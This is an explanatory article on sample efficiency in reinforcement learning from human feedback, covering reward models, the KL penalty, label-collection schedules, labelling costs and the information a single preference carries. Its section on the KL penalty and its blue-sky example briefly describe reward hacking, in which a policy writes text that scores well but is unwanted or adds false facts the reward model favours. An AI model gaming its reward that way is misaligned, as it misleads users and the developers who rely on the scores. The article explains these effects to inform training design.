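# Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how people in the training loop limit the speed of model improvement

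## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what does sample efficiency mean in it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to Atari games in 2017, OpenAI researchers applied it to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it widely known. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of three kinds of training that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Instruction tuning teaches the model to imitate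 example answers, RLHF adjusts it to people's preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to score the result, for example by testing whether code works.

Sample efficiency is the amount a model improves per unit of experience. In RLHF the unit that matters most is usually one human judgement, because a person has to read the outputs before choosing between them, and more computing power does not speed up that reading. Researchers also call a method efficient when it needs few attempts by the model, or little time. Reducing the number of judgements, the number of attempts or the time can increase one of the others.

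### From one choice to a reward model

Suppose someone asks a language model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the model produces two responses. Response A explains in four plain sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B explains the same physics correctly but brings in wavelengths and an inverse fourth power. A labeller, someone the developer pays to compare outputs, picks A. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

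A single label concerns two pieces of text. To carry it over to responses that nobody has read, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer outputs one number, a score, instead of a next word. The standard recipe assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

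If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

When the reward model is fitted, the loss for one label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so less expected choices are penalised more. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the option the labeller did not pick, so a pick of B would change the scores almost three times as much as a pick of A (0.73 against 0.27). A label that confirms a confident prediction therefore changes the scores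 very little.

A count of comparisons can overstate how much independent human judgement went into a model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into the data as if each were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting those examples at the expense of new ones.

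### Training the policy without letting it wander

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. In the next stage, the policy responds to a stream of prompts, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. The reward model scores each rollout without needing a person to take part. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This too can run without people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million rollouts for each policy against reward models trained on at most 60,000 labels.

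The policy trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score r that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses y, over many prompts x. In the second, π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would seldom have written. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. If a response scores 2 and the policy now produces it 20 times as often as the starting model did, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news articles, the penalty is 0.3 and the score after the penalty is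 1.7.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model only estimates human preferences, and it was trained on responses close to those of the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are still accurate. They also used the penalty to keep the text varied, coherent and on topic. Without it, the policy will learn to produce text that scores well but that no reader would want, a failure known as reward hacking.

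*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) sets out the theory, including an exact solution that shows how strongly β affects the policy. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales. If response A scores one point higher than response B, the odds of A over B are multiplied by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. At low β, a small error in the reward model therefore becomes a large error in behaviour. The effect is somewhat weaker in practice because real training runs stop short of the ideal policy (Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million rollouts). Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same formula in reverse, treating the policy's own change in probabilities as the score and training on the labelled pairs with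 no separate reward model.

### When the labels arrive

In the blue-sky example, suppose that after some training the policy writes short, friendly explanations but has also started adding charming facts that are false. The starting model never did this, so no labeller ever saw an example, and the reward model still gives these responses high scores because they have the simple, warm prose it has learned to favour. Another thousand labels on the starting model's responses would carry almost no information about the invented facts, whereas a few dozen labels on the current policy's responses might expose them. This is the argument for using on-policy data, which is data produced by the current version of the model.

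Developers can collect labels on three schedules, which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a study from Google DeepMind, define side by side:

- Offline RLHF gathers every label on the starting model's responses, fits one reward model and trains one policy.
- Periodic RLHF works in rounds. In their version each round adds 25,600 choices on the newest policy's responses, and the reward model and policy then train again from scratch on everything so far.
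- Online RLHF adjusts both models after every small batch, in their case 64 choices.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) call their procedure "online" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they trained new models about once a week, which makes it periodic in the sense above. Ziegler and colleagues ran an online system and then recommended collecting data in batches instead, because a bug in any one component stopped the whole system and they often discovered poor labelling only after a training run had finished. Periodic collection requires repeated rounds of labelling and retraining, which the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes as effective but expensive and slow.

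Much of the research comparing online and offline methods concerns new rollouts, not new human labels. Even offline RLHF trains its policy on new rollouts, which the old reward model scores, but DPO on a fixed dataset uses none. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that, with the same fixed set of preferences, methods like DPO can reach the best policy only if the data cover the whole range of possible responses, while reinforcement learning with new rollouts needs only partial coverage. Online training also did better in the experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), where policies trained offline were better at telling good responses from bad but wrote worse ones. Neither result settles whether collecting more human labels is worthwhile.

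Bai and colleagues ran the most useful test of whether fresher data helps when the number of labels is fixed. They trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of early models' responses. The other used an even mix of comparisons from early models, early models whose output a reward model filtered, and the weekly retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix, so the fresher data helped. The test was a single pair of runs and measured only helpfulness.

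Reward models also become less accurate as the model they score changes. Meta's researchers warned in *Llama 2* (2023) that accuracy can drop quickly without new labels on the latest model's responses. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly retraining chat models in a live product, reward models picked the preferred response in about 55–60% of later pairs from static chats and 50–55% from interactive ones, where chance is 50%. Some of this low accuracy may be because good responses are harder to tell apart. For that reason, the last reward model of Bai and colleagues scored 74% on early models' responses but only 67% on the newest, even though it had trained on labels from every stage. But in *CharacterFlywheel*, adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch, which suggests the older labels lacked some of the information needed to judge it.

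Collecting new comparisons on the model's own responses during training does not always help. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred the online policy roughly two times in three on summaries, but saw no difference on simple style tasks, where 5,000 labels were enough either way. The benefit also depends on the starting model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), the small model Phi-2 learned more from other models' responses in every setting, while Llama-3 learned more from its own. A plausible reason is that a weak model seldom writes a response worth preferring, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that on-policy comparisons can only rank what the model already produces. Lambert adds that two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, trained on pairs written entirely by other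 models, with a large Qwen model writing the better response and a tiny one writing the worse.

### Per judgement, per rollout, per hour

One on-policy preference pair can be as useful as several offline pairs. In *LIONs* (2024), a model that had already trained on 10,000 offline pairs needed 10,000 more online pairs to perform about as well on chat benchmarks as a model trained on 100,000 offline pairs. This is a gain per preference pair, and whether it also saves computing or time depends on how the pairs were produced.

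Suppose two hypothetical developers reach the same model quality in different ways. The first collects 20,000 judgements in a single batch, with 200 labellers working for two days, and then trains the model for a day on 100,000 rollouts. The second collects 2,000 judgements in ten rounds of 200. Before each judgement, the model writes 100 responses and a program picks the most informative pair to compare. Each round takes one day for labelling and checking and another for training on 100,000 rollouts.

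| | One large batch | Ten small rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Rollouts | 140,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Elapsed time | 3 days | 20 days |

For the same improvement, the small rounds need a tenth as many judgements as the large batch, but almost nine times as many rollouts and nearly seven times as long. A developer paying specialist doctors to compare answers would choose the small rounds. A developer with a release due next week would choose the large batch, and could shorten it further by hiring more labellers. Extra labellers would do little to speed up the small rounds, since each round has to wait for the training run before it.

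Published gains in sample efficiency also depend on what is counted. Asghari and colleagues matched the result of 200,000 offline judgements with fewer than 20,000 by training online and choosing which responses to compare. Their description implies about 32 rollouts per judgement, against about four in their offline version. The online method therefore used about a tenth as many judgements but only about a fifth fewer rollouts, roughly 640,000 against 800,000. Their experiment cannot show how elapsed time would change with real labellers, because a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human judgements.

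### Learning in the weights and learning in the conversation

All of these measures concern lasting changes to a model's weights. A language model can also adapt within a single conversation without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If the parent asking about the sky replies "shorter, and no numbers", the next answer will probably be shorter and free of numbers, because the correction is now part of the text the model works from. A new conversation starts without the correction unless the product has saved it as text and put it back into the prompt. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several responses and a reward model selects one to show, also improves what a user sees without changing the weights.

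Ouyang and colleagues roughly compared learning through training with learning from examples in the context. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with well-chosen examples before each request, so the examples recovered part of the benefit of training, though not most of it. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and later models use their context much better, so the gap may be quite different now. Ziegler and colleagues needed about 5,000 comparisons to train a cheerful style into a model's weights. A user can now ask for that style in a sentence, though the effect lasts only for that conversation.

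## How many human judgements has training used, and what do they cost?

Published counts of human judgements grew about two-thousandfold in six years, from 700 for a simulated robot in 2017 to 1.4 million for Meta's Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Each judgement also became more expensive as the work changed from watching video clips of a second or two in 2017 to reading long answers by 2023. Developers now pay doctors and lawyers to do some of the judging.

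### The record from 2017 to 2023

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, watched pairs of clips and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model trained on their choices scored everything else, so people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true score because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to get past the first level.

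In that paper's best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, so the researchers themselves compared 900 pairs of clips of the robot, which took them less than an hour.

People take longer to judge text than robot clips. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts, and their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes on average, about thirty times as long as for a pair of robot clips. Some of that time probably went on training and checking the labellers. But the task was also slow, because labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, then compared the two and rated their confidence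 on a nine-point scale.

| Study | Human judgements | Who judged | What they judged | What the training achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game, 900 for the backflip | Contractors, and the researchers for the backflip and two robot tasks | Pairs of clips, 1–2 seconds each | Nearly matched training on the true score for robots, mixed results on Atari |
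| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Hourly-paid labellers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Pairs of summaries | Labellers preferred a small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | 4–9 responses per prompt, mostly to OpenAI customers' requests | Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger |
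| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Two replies at each turn of a chat: 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, 44,000 for harmfulness | Crowdworkers preferred the final model to professional writers 57% of the time |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Annotators following Meta's guidelines | Two replies in conversations averaging about four turns | Won 36% and tied 31.5% of comparisons with ChatGPT, on prompts without coding or reasoning |

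In the early language-model projects, very few people did most of the judging. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of their data. They then chose which workers to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors more formally, testing how well they spotted sensitive content, ranked responses and wrote careful answers to delicate requests.

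These groups did not represent the people who would use the models. Of the 21 labellers who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree. Bai and colleagues invited only US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, after spot checks suggested that data from the international pool was considerably worse.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

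A backflip is one narrow goal, whereas an assistant has to write stories, answer factual questions, rewrite emails and summarise articles. Knowing what makes a good answer to one request helps little in judging answers to another. Nearly half of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model asked for new writing, and only 1.9% asked the model to extract information from a text. If that share held across the whole training set, the reward model learned to judge extraction from about 630 prompts. One of the largest labelling efforts of its time would then have used fewer prompts for extraction than the backflip took comparisons, although each prompt yielded several comparisons.

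The models also differed in how much they had learned before training on human feedback. The robot began with random movements, and its reward model started with no information about robots or flips. InstructGPT's policy and reward model both started from GPT-3, which had already learned a great deal about language from text. InstructGPT mostly needed the labels to learn which kinds of text people wanted, out of those it could already write.

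Researchers also count judgements differently. The 33,207 rankings for InstructGPT contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses labellers ranked each time. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use alignment data, points out that Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. Their crowdworkers therefore made more judgements than the 162,000 in the dataset. Christiano and colleagues kept ties and counted them as half a vote for each clip. Published counts sometimes conflict. *Llama 2* lists OpenAI's summary data as 176,625 comparisons, almost three times the figure OpenAI's researchers gave, possibly because the public release also includes evaluation data.

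Comparisons are only part of the human work. Labellers wrote example answers for about 13,000 InstructGPT prompts. Bai and colleagues first trained their reward models on votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which required no new labelling. Meta used about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets in addition to its own, and bought 27,540 written examples. It stopped buying examples after checking 180 of them and finding that the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones. It then moved more of its labelling effort to comparisons, which helps explain why it collected so many.

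Fewer judgements may also have been enough in each case. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons, but a smaller, better-chosen set might have produced a similar model.

### What one judgement costs

A judgement's labour cost is the time it takes multiplied by the hourly rate. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari run took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per label. Computing for the run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns, because labour cost about as much as computing.

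That conclusion held only because the clips were so short. The same researchers found that, beyond a certain minimum, judging time rose in proportion to clip length. The reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a short one, but less per second of video. For text, the average response in Meta's data was 234 tokens, or about 175 English words, so an annotator had to write a prompt and then read two responses, some 350 words in all, before each choice. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business article from Dagens PS, puts the average pay for an AI trainer at $31 an hour. At that rate, a two-minute comparison costs about $1, more than a hundred times the cost of a label in 2017.

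*RL Environments*, an online article, reports Nathan Lambert's estimate that Llama 2's training with human feedback cost $10–20 million. If all of that had been spent on comparisons, each would have cost $7–14. The true cost per comparison must be lower, because the total presumably also covers written examples, staff and computing. The article is a second-hand source, so even this rough upper limit is uncertain. Lambert's estimate for Llama 3.1, a year later, was over $50 million, with about 200 people working on the training.

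Judges who need to know the subject are paid more. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Testing a link takes seconds, but people without the relevant training can miss a wrong drug dose or a clause that a court would strike out.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, advertises $110–250 an hour for doctors and $60–150 for lawyers, and says its average is $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October. Some workers labelling data in Swedish reported earning as little as €3 an hour after advertisements had promised €26 or more, according to Dagens PS. Advertised rates are therefore a poor guide to what the average label costs.

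The cost of a comparison is the time it takes multiplied by the judge's hourly pay, so long comparisons that need experts are especially expensive. Suppose a doctor earning $180 an hour needs 20 minutes to compare two treatment plans. Each comparison costs $60, over 8,000 times as much as a comparison of robot clips, and a dataset the size of OpenAI's summary collection would cost $3.9 million. Hiring enough doctors could also be difficult. Mercor's chief executive says AI developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, though Mercor is a recruiter and has an interest in saying so.

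Better models can make expert work even more expensive. Much of this work now consists of writing problems that the model gets wrong and correcting its answers. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who does this for the data company Surge AI, said he had written problems he was convinced no model would solve within two years, then watched ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. A problem the model solves easily takes just as long to write but improves the model much less.

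### Tasks and rubrics written by experts

By 2025 developers were buying a lot besides preference labels. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", explains why. Automatic tests let models improve at coding by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria for grading an answer.

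The article follows a writer who lost work to AI and then joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric explaining what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours. At Mercor's average rate, a three-hour task would cost $333.

That is a lot for one task, but developers can use the task repeatedly. If a model makes 10,000 attempts and an automatic grader scores each one against the rubric, the expert's work costs about 3 cents per attempt. A preference label, by contrast, records a choice between two particular responses.

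The same economics apply to reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a shopping site, where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Kourabi and Patel estimate in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that a copied website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies spending of several million dollars. The company pays once and can reuse the sites for later models. Software engineers build the environments, while experts in each field often design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score the model's attempts. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

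The workforce has grown to match. OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT. Mercor has more than 100,000 experts in its network and says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. It says it pays them over $4 million a day in total. At its average rate, that would buy about 36,000 hours of work a day, or a little over eight hours a week for each active person, so many of them evidently work part-time. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a mixture of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people who also have a full-time job.

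Developers can also cut the cost of a task by allowing less time for it. A communications expert told bianet that a leading AI lab had drastically shortened the time allowed for each task on her project, while the number of workers tripled. Workers received no pay for tasks that exceeded the limit. The data became cheaper and arrived faster, but rushed workers are likely to read less carefully.

Developers of open models have disclosed some details about their recent training data. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained on preference pairs that other models generated, without human comparisons. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel.

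The figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's purchases come from analysts and journalists, not from the companies themselves. Confidentiality makes them hard to check. Managers on the writer's Mercor project referred only to "the client", and most companies that build environments sell them under exclusive contracts. Nobody can convert this spending into a number of human judgements either, because a $20,000 website might support thousands of training runs without containing any preference labels.

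## Why does each human judgement teach a model so little?

A preference label leaves out the reason for a person's choice, and usually the strength of the preference too. Labellers also disagree with one another, and many of the pairs they see have an obvious winner. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how much each problem reduces the information a label provides.

### At most one bit

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A ranking of more than two responses can carry more in total, but less per pair. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so a ranking of them carries at most 18.5 bits. They form 36 pairs, which makes about half a bit per pair.

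Labellers' mistakes reduce the amount further. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better response with probability a. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.726

This gives an accuracy of about 84%. The information in one label is then:

1 − H(a), where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

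H(a) is the uncertainty that remains about which response is better once the label is known. At 84% accuracy it is 0.64 bits, so the label carries 0.36 bits. At that rate, 200,000 labels carry at most about 9 kilobytes, the size of a 1,500-word plain text file. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would carry about 63 kilobytes.

Initial training on text gives a model far more information than human judgements do. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 learned about 3 bits per token (a word or part of a word), based on rough estimates of the model's size and training data. Over 10 trillion tokens, that comes to nearly 4 terabytes.

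Labels also become less informative as the reward model improves. If the model already assigns a 90% probability to one response being better, a label from an 84%-accurate labeller adds only 0.14 bits of information.

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, and called this poor. The formula works only if both groups were equally accurate. In that case, each group was right about 75% of the time and a label carried 0.20 bits. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right only 63% of the time and their labels carried 0.05 bits each.

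Annotators may disagree partly because of the question they are asked. In an experiment in *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed less often than those who judged helpfulness and safety separately.

| Judgements | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, labellers who produced the training data | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| InstructGPT, a separate group of labellers | 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 |
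| Bai and colleagues, researchers against crowdworkers | 63% | 75% | 0.20 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.65% | 74% | 0.18 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 81% | 0.29 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.53% | 79% | 0.25 |

The two separate answers together carry up to 0.55 bits, three times as much as the single answer, but the labeller has to make two judgements.

All these estimates assume that labellers are equally accurate on every pair. This is plainly false, but it makes little difference. At the opposite extreme, if InstructGPT's labellers had agreed perfectly on 45% of pairs and chosen at random on the rest, overall agreement would be the same and the average label would carry 0.45 bits instead of 0.36. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem, because they can raise agreement without raising accuracy. If most labellers favour long answers regardless of quality,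 for example, the formula overstates how much information the labels carry.

### When disagreement is a matter of taste

The formula also treats every disagreement as somebody's error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested that idea on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. People disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out ties and cases where everyone had only a slight preference.

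The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. More than 75% involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the labellers had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Errors such as invented facts contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

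Each judgement teaches a model little partly because a standard reward model cannot represent disagreement between people. When someone prefers a short answer and others don't, that person's label is still good evidence of what they like, but the model gives each response a single score for everybody. Zhang and colleagues found that such models predicted a clear winner even for pairs that split the labellers, including when they were trained on every individual judgement instead of the majority vote. Reward models that predicted a range of scores were better at recognising divisive pairs.

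### Telling a small improvement from chance

Suppose people prefer a new version of a model to the old one 55% of the time. How many comparisons does a developer need to tell this from an even split? The usual standard allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For independent comparisons, the number is:

((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

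The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. A labeller who spends two minutes on each comparison needs 26 hours to make 780 of them. Detecting a win rate of 60% would take only about 190 comparisons, and detecting one of 51% would take nearly 20,000.

Labellers' errors increase the number of comparisons needed because they pull the observed win rate towards 50%. If perfectly accurate judges would prefer the new version 55% of the time, labellers with InstructGPT's 84% accuracy would prefer it only 53.4% of the time. The developer would then need about 1,700 comparisons, or about 3,000 if the labellers were 75% accurate.

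People might slightly prefer explanations that give an example before the definition, but any two responses also differ in dozens of other ways. A reward model can learn such a weak preference only from hundreds or thousands of comparisons where one response gives the example first and the other doesn't.

### Comparisons with an obvious winner

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 5 points below another wins about once in 150 comparisons. A developer who sees the better response win 50 times out of 50 can tell that the gap in scores is large, but not whether it is 5 or 8.

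Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which indicates how precisely observations can estimate an unknown number. Zhao and Jun (2026) base their method for choosing comparisons on it in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. One comparison contributes p(1 − p) of information about the gap between two responses' scores, where p is the chance that the first response wins. An even pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a pair with a gap of 5 contributes 0.0066, about 38 times less.

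| Gap between scores | The worse response wins | Comparisons that equal one even comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time in 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 time in 4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 time in 21 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1 time in 149 | 38 |
| 10 | 1 time in 22,000 | 5,500 |

Estimating the gap between two responses' reward scores to within about half a point takes about 64 comparisons if the responses are equally good, and about 2,400 if the gap is 5 points.

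The value of a label depends on how well the reward model can already predict the winner. If it can't yet predict which response is better, a pair with an obvious winner is useful, because one label is enough to settle it. Once the model can predict the winner, another label on that pair adds almost nothing. Further labels on a close pair keep improving the estimate, even though labellers disagree most about close pairs and disagreement reduces the information per label. Zhao and Jun therefore direct questions to pairs whose winner is still in doubt. A pair can wait, even if the gap between its responses is very uncertain, when the lowest plausible gap leaves the same winner.

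Pairs in which one response is obviously better can still be useful for training, but nobody needs to pay people to label them when one response comes from a much stronger model, as with Olmo 3.

### How one-sided comparisons can make learning exponentially slow

The last column of the table grows exponentially, and the same growth appears in the theory of online RLHF. Labels show how often one response beats another, and an algorithm has to convert those frequencies into scores. When one response nearly always wins, a small error in the frequency becomes a large error in the score. In the worst case, the conversion multiplies errors by roughly exp(R), where R is the difference in score between the best and worst possible responses.

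Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that every earlier guarantee for online RLHF required a number of labels that grew exponentially with R, the largest possible gap in reward between two answers. R is often large in practice. For example, when a question has only one correct answer, almost everyone prefers it to a wrong one, which implies a very large gap.

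Li and Yan showed that some earlier methods can be as slow as their weak guarantees suggest. The guarantees alone could not show this, since a better proof might exist. One of Li and Yan's examples has three responses, with scores of R, R − 2 and 0, and a starting model that nearly always writes the worst. Some earlier methods compare each new response with one from the starting model. In this example, both good responses almost always win these comparisons, so the labels do not show which is better. They proved that the policy can stay short of the best one for up to exp(R)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 when R is 10. The proven shortfall is small and has a probability of at least 1 in 64, so the result does not show that such failures are typical.

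Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the comparison partner as training goes on. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages:

1. The policy writes one response to each prompt, and a fixed partner model writes the other. At first the partner is the starting model.
2. After each label, the policy trains on all the labels so far, with a bonus that encourages it to try responses that might beat the partner's more often.
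3. At the end of the stage, the resulting policy becomes the partner for the next one.

Each stage needs to raise the model's score by only about one point. A model that starts 10 points below the best possible response can therefore close the gap in about 10 stages, with comparisons that stay close enough to be informative throughout. The earlier methods in effect relied on comparisons with the same weak baseline to measure all 10 points.

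The number of labels in their guarantee grows in proportion to d × R⁷ / ε², leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features that determine people's preferences, and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The proof assumes that:

- people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and scores stay within a known range;
- the set of reward functions that the algorithm considers includes the true one;
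- preference probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the prompt and responses, an assumption that an appendix relaxes;
- the penalty for moving away from the starting model is very small, and the best policy is not too far from that model.

A seventh power is still very steep. If the remaining constants were equal, R⁷ would be larger than exp(R) for every range between 2 and about 21, so the new guarantee would be better only where the worse response wins less than once in a billion comparisons. Neither formula is a forecast of how many labels a project needs. The practical advice to compare the policy with a strong, regularly updated partner rests on the reasoning about one-sided pairs, which holds without the theorem.

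Experiments support that advice, but only modestly. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human labellers. On new prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for ordinary repeated DPO. They also tested which model should supply the second response in each comparison. When both responses came from the latest policy, its win rate against the starting model rose from 87% to 91% between the second and third rounds, but it rose only to 89% when one response came from the starting model.

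Later theory casts some doubt on whether special exploration is necessary. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm that always follows its current best estimate has a total shortfall that stays below a fixed limit, however long training lasts. One condition is that rewards have a maximum, and the proof uses a factor that grows exponentially with that maximum, so the limit could be very high.

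### One verdict on hundreds of words

A labeller comparing two of Llama 2's responses read about 350 words and made one choice. At 0.36 bits per label, that is about a thousandth of a bit per word. Suppose one answer about a leaking tap gives four correct steps and then names the wrong washer, and the labeller picks the other answer. The reason may have been the washer, the tone, the length or the numbered list. Working out which of these led to the choice is known as the credit assignment problem, and the reward model can do it only by combining many labels on different pairs.

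The same problem arises when the policy trains. Simple algorithms such as GRPO, which scores a response relative to others for the same prompt, give every token in a response the same credit. If a good response contains one bad sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too. Here the problem increases the number of rollouts needed but not the number of human labels, because the reward model scores the responses.

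*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calculates how little a single verdict can teach a model in the worst case. The model makes a series of yes-or-no choices, only one sequence is correct, and the model learns only at the end whether it succeeded. With 20 choices there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and each failure rules out just one. If the model received a verdict after every choice, it would need only 20 verdicts. Learning from human preferences is much easier than this, because people can prefer a half-right answer to an entirely wrong one.

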